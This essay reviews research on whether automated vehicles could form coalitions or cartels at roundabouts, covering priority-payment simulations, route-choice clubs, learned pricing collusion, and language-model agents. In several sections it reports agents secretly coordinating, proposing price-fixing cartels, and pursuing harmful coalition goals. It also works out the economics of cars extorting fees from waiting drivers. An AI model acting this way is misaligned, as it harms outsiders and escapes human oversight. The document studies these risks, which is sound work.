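The main simulation covered a junction of four roads, with at least 54,000 arriving cars in each scenario. Drivers valued their time at an average of 14.10 euros an hour, with wide variation. Most cars did better on average than under a first-come rule. The benefit was larger for drivers who valued their time highly, and it grew quickly as traffic increased. The average benefit was also higher than under an auction in every comparison. The results were noticeably worse when fewer cars took part.

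To test whether a car could gain by lying, one car in the simulation declared a false value of time while the others declared true ones. At 1,200 vehicles an hour, the lying car tended to end up worse off, whether it declared too much or too little. When the controller gave priority to cars with high declared values but there were no payments, exaggerating always left the car better off. The payments therefore seem to keep drivers honest. Rey and colleagues point out that this is empirical evidence, without a formal proof. Only one car lied at a time, so the test also doesn't show how the system would cope with a group of cars that agreed on what to declare.

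The car that stopped on its approach to collect payments lost money because traffic built up behind it. The queue gave its side of the junction a stronger claim to go first, so that side won more often, and winners have to pay. Three cars circling a roundabout would have no queue behind them to strengthen their claim, and a cartel that set its own fee wouldn't need to accept a rule that sometimes made it pay. The result is good evidence that this payment rule resists one kind of abuse, but it doesn't show that blocking is unprofitable when the blocker sets the price.

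### Compensation and extortion

Whether a payment is compensation or extortion depends on how the payer would have fared if the payee had not been there. The three circling cars are practicing extortion, because without them the driver at the southern entry would have driven straight in.

Taken literally, the test unfairly counts against cars making ordinary trips, because any car with the right of way delays a waiting driver slightly, and she would nearly always be better off without it. A fairer comparison for these cars is with the same car on the same trip if nobody could pay it. The car would then have kept its turn, so when it accepts payment to yield, it is selling a turn it already had.

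Suppose, with assumed numbers, that the waiting driver values her time at 1 cent a second and pays 4 cents for a gap.

- The seller is on its way across town. Without a deal, it would have kept its speed and she would have waited another 10 seconds, at a cost of 10 cents. She is 6 cents better off. If slowing down costs the seller 1 cent's worth of time, it is 3 cents better off.
- The seller is circling to sell gaps. If nobody could pay, it would have parked somewhere and she would have entered at once. She is 4 cents worse off, and the seller has gained at her expense.

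The two cases involve the same manoeuvre at the same price, and differ only in what the seller would have done without the prospect of payment.

Ford's rows of cars pass the test if they get everyone through the roadworks sooner on average, as the inventors expect, because a typical driver held between them is then better off than she would be without them. The same rows would fail if they formed on a clear road and charged drivers to pass.

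Some cases are hard to judge. An empty robotaxi has to wait somewhere between rides, and its operator might claim that circling is cheaper than parking. It would help to check whether the car also circles when nobody is queuing. A car could also make a genuine trip but drive more slowly than it needs to, in which case the fee is part compensation and part extortion.

### The upper limit of a fee

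A driver will pay no more than the delay is worth to her:

highest fee = value of time × delay avoided

The delay avoided is the extra time she would lose by refusing. Time already spent in the queue doesn't count, because paying can't recover it. If she values her time at $20 an hour, the 50-cent offer in the opening example is worth accepting only if refusing would delay her by more than 90 seconds. A detour that took less time than the wait would reduce the most she should pay.

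Suppose every driver values her time at $20 an hour and would wait 60 seconds longer if she refused to pay. She would then pay at most $20 × 60/3600, or about 33 cents. If 600 drivers an hour pay that fee, the coalition takes in $200 an hour. If it uses three cars whose time is worth $30 an hour each, its costs are $90 an hour and its profit is $110. With a threatened delay of 27 seconds, drivers would pay at most 15 cents each, and the coalition would break even.

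Reaching 600 payers an hour would be hard, because the cars would have to open a gap somewhere on the roundabout every six seconds. Three cars circling the 90-metre ring pass its four entries a total of about 3,360 times an hour, so they would have to open a gap on roughly one pass in six and recover their spacing each time.

The break-even point depends heavily on what the cars' time is worth. An idle robotaxi might cost its owner only $5 an hour in electricity and wear. Three would cost $15 an hour, and a threatened delay of 4.5 seconds would cover that. A robotaxi that turned down paying passengers in order to circle would need to threaten a much longer delay.

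The coalition is also unlikely to collect the full 33 cents, because a driver who paid that much would be no better off than if she had refused. If she and the coalition split the benefit equally, the fee would be about 17 cents. Income would then fall to $100 an hour, only $10 more than the cost of three cars at $30 an hour each.

### Unequal drivers, payment costs and people who can't pay

Drivers don't all value their time at $20 an hour. A single fee of 33 cents would deter those who value a minute at less than that and undercharge those who value it at more. If values averaged $20 an hour but varied in the same proportion as those in *Pay for Intersection Priority*, the best single fee for a 60-second delay would be about 23 cents. Around 64% of drivers would pay it, so 600 drivers would bring in about $87. That is less than half of the $200 and slightly less than the $90 cost of the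 cars.

The coalition could earn more by charging each driver according to how much she values her time, but it would have to find that out. A driver who expected a personalized price would have reason to understate her hurry. The coalition might instead guess how much she values her time from the make of her car, or from how long similar drivers had waited before paying.

Richer drivers also tend to be willing to pay more to save time, so charging for priority favours them. Vasirani and Ossowski suggest in defence of their auction that rich drivers would contribute more to the upkeep of public roads. That defence wouldn't apply to a cartel, because the money would go to the owners of the circling cars.

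Processing costs matter because the fee is so small. If each payment costs 10 cents to process, 600 payments cost $60, and the threatened delay needed to break even rises from 27 seconds to 45. The same charge would exceed the payments in the auction by Rey and colleagues, which are fractions of a cent. A coalition could save money by adding up each driver's fees and billing her once a month, but she would then need an account with it before she reached the roundabout.

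Some drivers will be unable to take part because they have no account, suitable phone or connection. The direct-payment scheme at junctions sets the value of time for their cars at zero, so the controller gives no weight to their delay when it chooses the order. They pay nothing, but they can wait longer so that others can go first, and they receive no compensation.

On a single-lane entry, a driver who can't pay is also a problem for the cartel. With 600 payers an hour spread evenly over four entries, one pays at each entry every 24 seconds. Holding a non-payer at the front for a minute delays two or three payments, worth about 83 cents in total at the full fee. Letting her in free would be cheaper, but other drivers could then pretend they couldn't pay. The cartel could also ask the driver behind to pay for her, as cars in the auction by Carlino and colleagues bid for the car at the front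 of their lane. He would be paying to move up one place, and would be charged again at the yield line.

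## Coalitions of vehicles in traffic simulations

A cartel can charge a fee only if several cars with different owners are already acting together. The nearest result in published simulations concerns route choice. Psarou, Descormier and Kucharski (2025), in *Equilibria in Routing Games With Connected Autonomous Vehicles May Not Be Strong*, simulated a small road network where three automated cars could all arrive sooner by switching routes together, although none would gain by switching alone. The authors call such a group a club. The other drivers lost far more time than the three cars saved.

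### Two routes and an adaptive traffic light

All cars in the simulation travel between the same two points, and each leaves at its own fixed time every day. A car can take Route 0 or the longer Route 1. The routes meet at a traffic light that splits 40 seconds of green between them in each 50-second cycle. Route 1 normally gets 19 seconds and Route 0 gets 21. If two or more cars used Route 1 the day before, Route 1 gets 31 seconds and Route 0 gets 9.

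The main example has ten automated cars and five human drivers. The humans stay on Route 0 at first, so the automated cars can choose their routes in 1,024 combinations. Psarou and colleagues ran every combination in SUMO, an open-source program that simulates the movement of each vehicle, and recorded how long each car took.

When every car uses Route 0, total travel time is at its minimum, and no car can save time by moving to Route 1 alone, because it would take the longer road and get no extra green time. But if cars 1 and 5 move together, the light gives them more green time and both save time. Car 6 also saves time by joining them. The table gives travel times in seconds for five of the automated cars, and the average for all ten.

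| Automated cars on Route 1 | Car 0 | Car 1 | Car 5 | Car 6 | Car 7 | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 58 | 59 | 59 | 51 | 48.3 |
| 1, 5, 6 | 77 | 52 | 52 | 57 | 59 | 56.6 |
| 1, 5, 6, 7 | 77 | 52 | 53 | 57 | 52 | 55.8 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6, 7 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 71 | 55.1 |
| 0, 1, 5, 6 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 57 | 60 | 54.4 |

Cars 1, 5 and 6 save 6, 7 and 2 seconds by switching. Car 0 goes from 27 seconds to 77, an increase of exactly one cycle of the light, which suggests that it just misses the shortened green on Route 0 and has to wait for the next one.

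### Strong equilibrium

The starting state is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong equilibrium, a stricter concept that the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no group of agents can all gain by changing their actions together.

Write g_i(x) for the payoff of car i in state x. The payoff here is the travel time with a minus sign, so a higher payoff means a shorter trip. The two conditions are:

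- Nash equilibrium: for every car i, g_i(x) ≥ g_i(x after i switches)
- Strong equilibrium: for every group C, at least one car i in C has g_i(x) ≥ g_i(x after all of C switches)

A group counts only if every member gains. Cars 1, 5 and 6 all gain, so the starting state is not strong. Proving that a state is strong is harder because it requires checking every possible group. Ten cars can form 1,023 groups, and 30 can form more than a billion. Psarou and colleagues therefore expect larger networks to need search methods that skip most combinations.

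### Why the club changes its members

Once the three cars have switched, other cars may want to follow, or a member may want to go back. The study tests for this with two conditions. Here, g_i(I) is the payoff of car i when exactly the cars in club I are on Route 1.

- Internal stability: g_i(I) ≥ g_i(I without i) for every member i, so no member gains by leaving
- External stability: g_j(I) ≥ g_j(I with j added) for every car j outside the club, so no outsider gains by joining

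If both conditions hold, the new state is a Nash equilibrium.

The club of cars 1, 5 and 6 is not externally stable, because car 0 could cut its trip from 77 seconds to 53 by joining, and car 7 could cut its trip from 59 to 52. If both join, however, car 7 takes 71 seconds, so it does better by returning to Route 0, where it takes 60. This leaves cars 0, 1, 5 and 6 on Route 1, and no automated car can then gain by moving alone.

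Car 0 is now a member, but its trip takes almost twice as long as before the club existed. It joined because staying out had become even worse. It would save time if everyone returned to Route 0, but cars 1, 5 and 6 would each lose time.

The coalition is also stable if cars 0 and 4 join cars 1 and 5 instead. Human drivers may switch routes as well. After cars 0, 1, 5 and 6 have settled on Route 1, one of the five humans gains by switching to it, and no automated car then has a reason to move. Car 1's saving shrinks to one second, and the average time for automated cars rises to 59.9 seconds. Most of that increase must fall on the five cars missing from the table, which is odd, because a car has just left the route they use.

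This kind of stability covers only moves by one car at a time. Psarou and colleagues did not search for groups again once the club had settled, so they decline to call the final state a strong equilibrium, although they label it as one in a chart.

### What the club costs everyone else

The original three members save 15 seconds between them. The other seven automated cars lose 98 seconds, and the human drivers lose time as well.

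Psarou and colleagues suggest that a robotaxi operator such as Waymo or Baidu's Apollo Go could find clubs by simulating the next day's traffic overnight. But an operator that owned all ten automated cars would have no reason to form this club, since its fleet would spend 83 more seconds on the road. The club benefits only owners who don't bear the other cars' losses. It is a coalition in the sense used here, but it isn't a cartel because nobody pays the members.

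The average trip by an automated car gets 17% longer when the three cars switch, from 48.3 to 56.6 seconds. The paper's text gives a rise of about 30% in average travel times, with a slightly larger increase for human drivers than for automated cars. That slightly larger increase can't explain the difference, because human drivers' trips would have to get longer by roughly half or more to bring the overall figure to 30%.

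The 30% may instead be an average of each car's percentage change, because the chart behind it shows travel times relative to the starting state. Car 0 would then count for much more, since its trip nearly triples. If the five cars missing from the table all slowed in the same proportion, this method would give about 26% for the automated cars. The paper doesn't explain how the 30% was calculated. The 17% is a better measure of how much time the automated cars lost.

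Clubs could form in 244 of the settings that Psarou and colleagues simulated. These settings had different green times, thresholds of two or three cars, and either 5 or 13 human drivers alongside the ten automated cars, so the result doesn't depend on one particular signal plan. But all 244 are variations on the same small network, and they leave open how often clubs would form elsewhere.

### Fixed signals, yield signs and roundabouts

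The club depends on a light that responds to traffic. Psarou and colleagues argue that no club can form with a fixed light. If a group moves to the empty Route 1, the last of its cars to drive through can't be faster than if it had switched alone and had a clear road. Since it wouldn't have gained by switching alone, it can't gain by switching with the group.

The authors also found no clubs when a yield sign replaced the light, and they suspect the same reason, that extra cars never make a route faster. Cars also yield at roundabouts, so this seems to count against coalitions there, but the finding applies to a network where everyone starts on the better route. *Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Routing Decisions* (Psarou, Akman and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a yield-sign network, describes a second Nash equilibrium in which all 22 drivers take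 the longer road because it has priority. They would all arrive sooner if they moved to the shorter road together, so the equilibrium isn't strong, but the coalition that would break it includes every driver and so harms none of them.

Adding cars to a route through a roundabout could in principle speed up that route. Cars entering from the west hold back the southern queue, so more cars can enter from the east. Those cars hold back the northern queue, so fewer cars drive past the western entry.

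An example with assumed numbers shows how weak this effect is. Suppose all drivers go straight across, and the north, east and south roads always have queues. The *Highway Capacity Manual* formula gives the western entry a capacity of about 640 cars an hour when 500 an hour arrive from the west, and about 665 when 600 arrive. The extra 100 cars raise capacity by only about 25, so the wait gets longer. At these flows, a coalition that could choose only its arrival road would gain nothing from the effect.

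Unlike the cars in the club study, cars at a roundabout can also choose their speed and spacing. On the 90-metre ring described earlier, it takes three circling cars to keep waiting drivers out. The adaptive light likewise has a threshold that a single car can't reach.

With the numbers assumed earlier, three circling cars made a profit of $110 an hour, or about $37 each. One car circling alone would pay its running costs and have nothing to sell. A ring with no circling cars would then be a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, like the two-route network before the club forms. This follows from the definitions and the assumed fee, but nobody appears to have simulated it.

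### Could separate cars learn to form a coalition?

Psarou and colleagues found the club by checking every combination of routes. The formation process they propose also requires a lot of knowledge, because the car that acts as leader must know how long every car would take under each combination. The leader sends out invitations overnight, and the members switch routes the next morning. The traffic light responds only the day after, so the members must first accept a day on the slower road. Psarou and colleagues present this as one plausible process and don't claim that real clubs would form this way.

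Cars could instead use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually favours those that earn a higher reward. In these simulations, the reward is usually for a shorter trip. In the yield-sign network, Psarou, Akman and colleagues found that a single learning car quickly settled on the best route with every algorithm they tried. When ten cars learned at once, five of seven standard algorithms failed to settle on it within 8,000 simulated days (about 22 years). Each car was adapting to others that were still changing their behaviour.

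That was an easy problem, because the best route was the one the human drivers were already taking. Learning to form a club would be harder. Suppose each car tries Route 1 at random on 5% of days. Cars 1 and 5 would try it on the same day about once in 400 days, and both would have to use it again the next day to benefit from the longer green. On most other days, a car that tried Route 1 would only learn to avoid it. This is a reason to doubt that simple learners would form such a club by chance, but it is much weaker evidence about cars that can send messages or simulate the results in advance.

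### Cars trained to be selfish, altruistic or malicious

*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when vehicles that learn separately have different aims. The study simulated 1,200 drivers in Csömör, a small town in Hungary, each with three possible routes. After 1,000 simulated days, automated cars replaced 377 of the human drivers. Each automated car had its own neural network, learned only from its own trips and could not communicate with the others. For the next 3,000 days only the automated cars learned, and for the last 2,000 the humans adapted too.

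In each experiment, the researchers gave all the automated cars the same type of reward, and they ran each one three times. The table shows the average change in travel time compared with the period before automation, so a minus sign means shorter trips.

| Type | What the reward favours | Automated cars | Human drivers | All traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | A short trip for the car itself | −4.57% | +0.70% | −0.96% |
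| Collaborative | Short trips for itself and other automated cars | −4.28% | +0.71% | −0.86% |
| Competitive | A short trip for itself and long trips for humans | −4.59% | +0.75% | −0.93% |
| Social | Short trips for itself and everyone | −4.21% | +0.66% | −0.87% |
| Altruistic | Short trips for everyone | +23.06% | −0.27% | +7.06% |
| Malicious | Long trips for humans | +36.29% | +5.43% | +15.12% |

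The collaborative cars come closest to a coalition, because their reward includes the travel time of the other automated cars. They did slightly worse than the selfish cars, so giving separate learners a shared interest was not enough to produce extra benefit for the group. Human drivers lost a little time when the automated cars were selfish, because those cars took over the best routes, and they lost about the same amount when the cars were collaborative.

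The malicious cars significantly delayed human drivers but lost even more time themselves. With 823 human drivers and 377 automated cars, the percentages imply that the malicious cars' total lost time was about three times the delay they caused the humans. Even a fee equal to the full value of the humans' delay wouldn't have made up for that loss, unless an hour of an automated car's time was worth less than a third of an hour of a driver's, as it might be if the car were empty.

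The malicious cars used the longest route more than automated cars did in the other experiments. Akman and colleagues think this is because that route has priority where the routes meet, so traffic on it can hold up queues on the other roads. Cars circling a roundabout would have the same advantage. The malicious cars apparently learned to exploit priority without exchanging messages, but only because the researchers rewarded them for delaying people.

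The altruistic cars were supposed to shorten everyone's trip, but total traffic got slower. A single car has little effect on the average trip time, so it gets a poor signal about which of its choices helped. The malicious cars may have faced a similar difficulty, and better learners might be able to cause the same delay with less harm to themselves.

### Cars that count their effect on others

Researchers can give each car a clearer signal by rerunning the simulation without that car and measuring how much everyone else's trips change. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues, 2025) added this measure to the reward in a yield-sign network. Selfish automated cars averaged 62 to 66 seconds per trip, depending on the algorithm, and human drivers averaged 64 to 70. When the automated cars counted their effect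 on one another, their average fell to 57 or 58 seconds and the human average to 51 or 52.

The human drivers gained even though the automated cars considered only their own group. In this network, the best outcome for the automated cars is also the best for everyone, so a group that coordinates well helps outsiders too. The selfish cars did worse because they failed to coordinate.

A follow-up from October 2026 found that the interests of automated cars and human drivers conflicted in a larger network. In *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,035 drivers in the German city of Ingolstadt and replaced 40% of them with automated cars. With selfish rewards, trips by automated cars got 3.74% shorter and trips by human drivers got 1.66% longer. When the automated cars also gave a small weight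 to their effect on all other traffic, the increase for human drivers fell to 1.06%.

The automated cars' reported saving also rose with the social reward, but only from 3.74% to 3.79%, while results varied by about 0.7 percentage points between runs. When the weight was doubled, the automated cars' saving fell by 1.3 points, and the humans gained only another 0.1.

In one of the study's experiments, the researchers gave the social reward only to the 10% of automated cars whose route choices most affected traffic. These considerate cars' trips became 0.18% longer than before automation, while the selfish automated cars' trips became 4.21% shorter. When the researchers picked the 10% at random, the gap was much smaller, with trips 3.45% shorter for the considerate cars and 3.78% shorter for the selfish ones. The cars most able to delay others therefore seem to lose the most by being considerate,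 and at a roundabout those would be the cars already on the ring.

### Road rules and lanes that emerge in training

The idea that driving conventions can emerge without anyone programming them is several years older. In *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020) trained simulated cars to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. The cars learned to stop at signals, keep to lanes, leave a safe distance, slow down for pedestrians and separate fast traffic from slow. The first car to reach a junction was also the first to leave it about 85% of the time. Nobody told the cars which state of the traffic signal meant stop, so they had to settle on a convention.

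The conventions depended on traffic density and sensor reliability. With few cars on the road, the vehicles moved through a junction as if it were a roundabout, but in heavier traffic they kept to lanes on one side of the road and followed the signals. They also relied more on rules when the researchers made the cars' sensors less reliable. In a separate test where each car could send a one-bit message to the car behind, cars with worse sensors used the messages more consistently to show where they were heading.

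These experiments show that cars can learn who should give way and how to use messages to coordinate. But Pal and colleagues trained all the cars to maximize their combined reward, and every car used the same neural network. There were no outsiders to exploit and no separate owners, so the results give little evidence about whether rival cars would learn rules in their own favour.

In a more recent study, each car did pursue its own speed. Chen, Li and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Interest and Systemic Benefits*, simulated automated and human-driven cars on a three-lane ring road one kilometre long. The automated cars learned when to change lanes, and their reward was their own speed minus a small penalty for each lane change. The researchers tested whether selfish cars would reach what they call collective rationality, meaning that automated and human-driven cars both travel at least as fast as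 they would without the training. They ran the test with 12 combinations of traffic density and share of automated cars.

The automated cars tended to gather in the middle and left lanes and follow one another closely, while more of the human drivers moved to the right. The road's capacity rose by 90 to 130 vehicles an hour in each lane. According to a bargaining model fitted to the results, human drivers received about 65% of the benefit.

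The claim that everyone gained holds in all 12 cases only if a group that is up to 4% slower than before counts as no worse off. The automated cars also shared one neural network, on the assumption that they belonged to the same company. The benefit came partly from the simulation's assumption that an automated car follows 1 second behind another automated car but 1.25 seconds behind a human driver.

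If cars on a single-lane roundabout also learned to bunch together, this would work against a cartel, because bunched traffic makes it easier for waiting drivers to enter. Rewarding cars for speed gives them no reason to spread out evenly or keep circling, and no car in these simulations could earn anything from the drivers it kept waiting.

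## How learning agents come to collude over money

To test whether software can learn to collude, economists have used programs as sellers in simulated markets. They reward each program for its own profit and check whether prices settle above the competitive level. Some programs learn by trial and error and never communicate. Newer ones run on language models, the technology behind chatbots, and can write to each other.

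### How a Q-learning seller updates its estimates

Many of the trial-and-error studies use Q-learning, a basic form of reinforcement learning. The program keeps a table with one number for every action it could take in every situation. The number estimates how much the program will earn in the long run if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. After each round, the program corrects the number for the action it has just taken:

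new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. The discount factor δ is the weight, from 0 to 1, the program gives to the next round. The program usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but sometimes picks one at random to learn what happens.

This example uses assumed numbers. The payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier: 3 each if both cars hold out, 1 each if both undercut, and 4 for a car that undercuts alone. The learning rate is 0.15 and the discount factor is 0.95. Car B holds out if both cars did the same thing in the previous round, and otherwise undercuts.

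If both cars always hold out, car A's earnings are worth 3/(1 − 0.95), or 60. Suppose A's table lists the value of undercutting as 62, which is too high. A undercuts and earns 4. In the next round B undercuts too, so A can earn only 1, and then both go back to holding out. A's position after undercutting is therefore worth 1 + 0.95 × 60, or 58, which makes undercutting worth 4 + 0.95 × 58, or 59.1. Each correction moves A's estimate only part of the way towards 59.1, and the first lowers it from 62 to 61.6. A has to undercut eight times before the estimate drops below 60 and A prefers holding out.

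The experiment in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) used a rule like B's, which punishes a deviation for one round and then returns to the high price. Q-learning learns too slowly for a live market, so the researchers took the rule from Q-learning programs that had already settled on it in a simulation.

In the example, B already has a rule and A only has to learn how to respond. When both programs learn at once, no general theorem guarantees that they will settle on anything, so researchers run simulations to see whether they do.

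### Forcing one seller to undercut

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning algorithms set prices for sellers in a simulated market. The algorithms exchanged no messages, had no instructions to collude and started with no information about the market. They typically ended up setting prices somewhat below the monopoly price but much higher than the competitive price.

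In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) rebuilt the experiment. Two sellers choose from 15 prices, and each remembers only the prices both charged in the previous round. Each seller's table therefore covers 225 situations and holds 3,375 numbers. The competitive price is about 1.47 and the monopoly price about 1.93. According to the demand formula, each seller earns 0.22 a round at the competitive price and 0.34 at the monopoly price. A seller that undercuts a rival charging the monopoly price can earn about 0.41 a round until the rival reacts.

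High prices alone don't prove collusion. Economists also require a system of rewards and punishments that gives each seller a reason to keep its price up. To look for one, Calvano and colleagues waited until the programs had settled, then forced one seller to undercut the other. The rival cut its price too, and both prices then gradually returned to their old level. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found the same response. The rival's price fell in 1,013 of their 1,024 pairs, and prices returned to their earlier pattern in 1,006, after about five rounds on average.

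*Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion* (Klein, 2018) describes a related experiment in which two sellers took turns setting prices. This is a little closer to a roundabout, where cars pass an entry one after another. Each seller could choose from only seven prices, like a fee of 0 to 60 cents in steps of 10. Klein ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 500,000 rounds each. In 667 runs, profits ended above the competitive level and neither seller could gain by changing its strategy. In 241 of those, the sellers earned as much as a monopolist would.

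Klein then forced one seller to deviate in those 241 runs. This set off a price war, and the seller that deviated lost money overall. But he had selected runs in which neither seller could gain by changing its strategy, so deviating could not have been profitable. The 667 runs are better evidence because they show how often the programs reached such a state on their own.

That result depended on the small number of prices. When the sellers had 25 prices to choose from, almost no runs ended in an equilibrium. Prices drifted down in small steps and then jumped back up. The same seller always raised its price first, which benefited the other seller at its own expense. Even so, average prices stayed above the competitive level.

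### High prices without a working threat

Prices can also stay high because the programs have failed to learn a better strategy. Calvano and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Short-sighted firms with no memory held back even more output than far-sighted firms that could remember past rounds. A firm with no memory can't punish its rivals for what they did earlier, so a threat of punishment can't explain why they held back.

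Lopes de Moraes and De Losso argue that the sellers in the better-known experiment don't have a working threat either. They turned learning off in their 1,024 pairs and examined the rules the programs had learned. When they forced a seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, the rival's price fell in 960 pairs, much as it did after an undercut. A car that punished others for asking a higher fee would do little to enforce a cartel. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from any starting point, so the recovery after an undercut didn't show that the programs had recognised a deviation.

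They also calculated the most profitable sequence of prices against each rival's fixed rule. Undercutting for one round lost money in 92% of pairs, as the punishment theory predicts. But the best sequence raised profits by 17.5% on average. The high prices lasted because the programs had never found that sequence.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reached a different result with another learning program, which can choose any price instead of picking from a list. In successful runs, punishment generally supported the high prices. Where it didn't, a seller could typically gain only hundredths of a percent by deviating. Whether learned collusion includes a real deterrent therefore seems to depend on how the software learns.

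The driver at the yield line pays the high fee in either case, but the difference matters for how long the fee would last. If nothing deters undercutting, the first carmaker to calculate its best response would have a reason to lower its price.

### Shorter training and a final round

The sellers in the experiment by Calvano and colleagues typically took hundreds of thousands of rounds to finish learning. They began raising prices much earlier, but a real firm would still lose money while its software tried bad prices.

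More recent algorithms can learn faster. *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained Markets* (Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi, 2025) models two airlines selling a limited number of seats over 20 rounds before departure. It compares two algorithms, PPO and DQN, that use neural networks instead of a table. PPO trained on 1,000 sales periods, or 20,000 rounds, and DQN on 50,000 sales periods, or a million rounds. A training run takes less than an hour on a laptop.

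The airlines competed at first, because a competitive price was the best response while both were choosing largely at random. As random choices became rarer, each airline could adapt to a more predictable rival, and prices gradually rose. On a scale where 0 is competition and 1 is perfect collusion, PPO reached an average of 0.43 and DQN 0.23. Both figures are lower than in earlier experiments with simpler markets.

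In theory, this market should have no collusion. Nobody can punish an undercut in the last round, so both airlines should compete then. That removes any reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the start. The DQN sellers instead kept prices high for most of the sales period and undercut each other near the end. Cars on a ring face a similar deadline if they know when one of them will leave to pick up a passenger.

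The forced-deviation test gave weak evidence of punishment. The airlines' learned rules set a lower price after a rival's undercut, but when the researchers made one DQN airline undercut the other, the rival reacted only slightly. Over the whole sales period, the punishment did no more than cancel the deviating airline's gain, and the rival lost 0.2% of its profit.

Most of these experiments have only two sellers. Calvano and colleagues found that collusion weakened as they added sellers, but remained substantial with three or four. The sellers also usually run the same learning software. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) objects that real firms use different models and instructions, see different information and update their software at different times. This objection is weaker for cars if Templeton is right that only a handful of driving systems will operate in any one area.

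### Petrol stations in Germany

The main evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations, where the economists Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu studied prices from 2016 to 2019. They had no list of stations that used pricing software, so they inferred which ones did from changes in how each station set its prices.

Friedrich and colleagues cite the 2024 published version for a 38% increase in fuel retailers' margins after stations adopted the software, enough to raise a margin of 8 cents a litre to about 11. Klein cites the 2020 working paper, which reported an average increase of 28% where two competing stations had both adopted it. The two figures may cover different groups of stations.

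Margins rose gradually, as one would expect if the programs were learning to keep prices up. But the economists couldn't inspect the software, and there are other explanations. Klein describes a theoretical model by Harrington in which a software company supplies competing firms and designs its program knowing that a firm using it may face a competitor that uses it too. Prices then rise without any learning. Carmakers that bought their driving software from the same supplier could end up in a similar position.

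### Language models with a message channel

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that earlier pricing programs often need long training and may be easy for competitors to exploit, while language models can work from written instructions in many settings. *Institutional AI* (2026), which tests rules for preventing collusion, describes an earlier experiment in which language-model firms with a lasting memory divided up markets without communicating.

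*An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* tested language models that could send private messages while trading in an auction. Their instructions included permission to stay silent but no suggested use for the channel. Each auction had three buyers, three sellers and eight rounds, and a model played every role. Buyers and sellers submitted sealed bids and asking prices, and each trade took place at the price halfway between the two.

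Sellers often agreed on minimum prices or took turns at winning trades. In one game, a seller running on Claude Opus 4, whose cost was 6, urged the others to ask at least 70. Another model, o3, read the record of each game and scored the agents' conduct from 0 to 10 for illegality. The table groups the models by developer and shows the share of games with a score of 7 or more.

| Developer | Model | Games scored 7 or more |
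|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen-3 235B | 57% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 (no reasoning) | 36% |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 (no reasoning) | 32% |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 71% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 26% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39% |
| Mistral AI | Medium 3 | 47% |
| OpenAI | o4-mini | 62% |
| OpenAI | o3 | 51% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 23% |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 75% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Mini Beta | 30% |
| xAI | Grok 3 Beta (no reasoning) | 19% |

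These rates are rough. The scorer was one of the models in the test, and it scored sellers on evidence of anticompetitive conduct rather than on how much they gained, so a seller could score highly for proposing a scheme that didn't work. The write-up doesn't give the number of games per model, so small differences in the table may be due to chance.

Some high scores are debatable too. In a version where sellers couldn't message each other, one seller agreed to ask 40 while a buyer bid 64, so that they would trade at 52. The scorer gave this a 9. Such a deal may break the rules of a sealed auction, but in most markets it would be an ordinary sale.

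The instructions probably encouraged collusion as well. They told each agent only to maximise profit, and said that another system handled risk checks. The experiment didn't test whether an explicit ban on price fixing would have stopped the collusion. All the models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The experiment does show that models from several companies would propose a cartel without anyone suggesting it.

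### Private channels in cooperative teams

Newer experiments test agents that are supposed to work together. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave teams of language-model agents tasks such as assigning software work, scheduling meetings, and moving patients and supplies between hospital departments. In the main experiment, two members of each team also shared a secret channel.

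This resembles traffic more than an auction does, because people generally want cars to accommodate one another. The worry on a roundabout is that a few cars will cooperate only among themselves.

The researchers measured what the agents did as well as what they wrote. An agent's regret is how much more it could have earned with its best choice, given everyone else's choices. The coalition's advantage is then:

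coalition advantage = average regret of the outsiders − average regret of the members

A positive number means the members came closer to their best possible result than the outsiders did. GPT-5.4 separately scored the messages for collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

The team tested 19 models. With ordinary instructions, adding the secret channel increased the coalition's advantage in 11 of them but raised the message score by a point or more in only two. When the researchers told the two agents to maximise their combined reward, both measures flagged 15 models.

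The increase in 11 models is weak evidence that a private channel is enough to cause collusion. If the channel made no difference, about half the models would show an increase by chance, and 11 or more would do so about one time in three. An increase in 15 or more would occur by chance only about one time in a hundred, so the effect of the instructions is much clearer. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that the secret channel gave the pair more room to communicate, which may have helped them even without secrecy.

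The agents' messages didn't reliably predict their actions. Some agents wrote plans to collude but then often made choices that didn't serve those plans. The researchers call this "collusion on paper". Others gained an advantage without writing anything that looked suspicious. The auction scores may therefore overstate some agents' success and miss that of others.

In the hospital task, the researchers gave some coalitions harmful or selfish goals. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved these goals more reliably than coalitions made up only of departments. On a single-lane roundabout, the cars already on the ring similarly control something that the other cars need.

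### From sellers to cars on a ring

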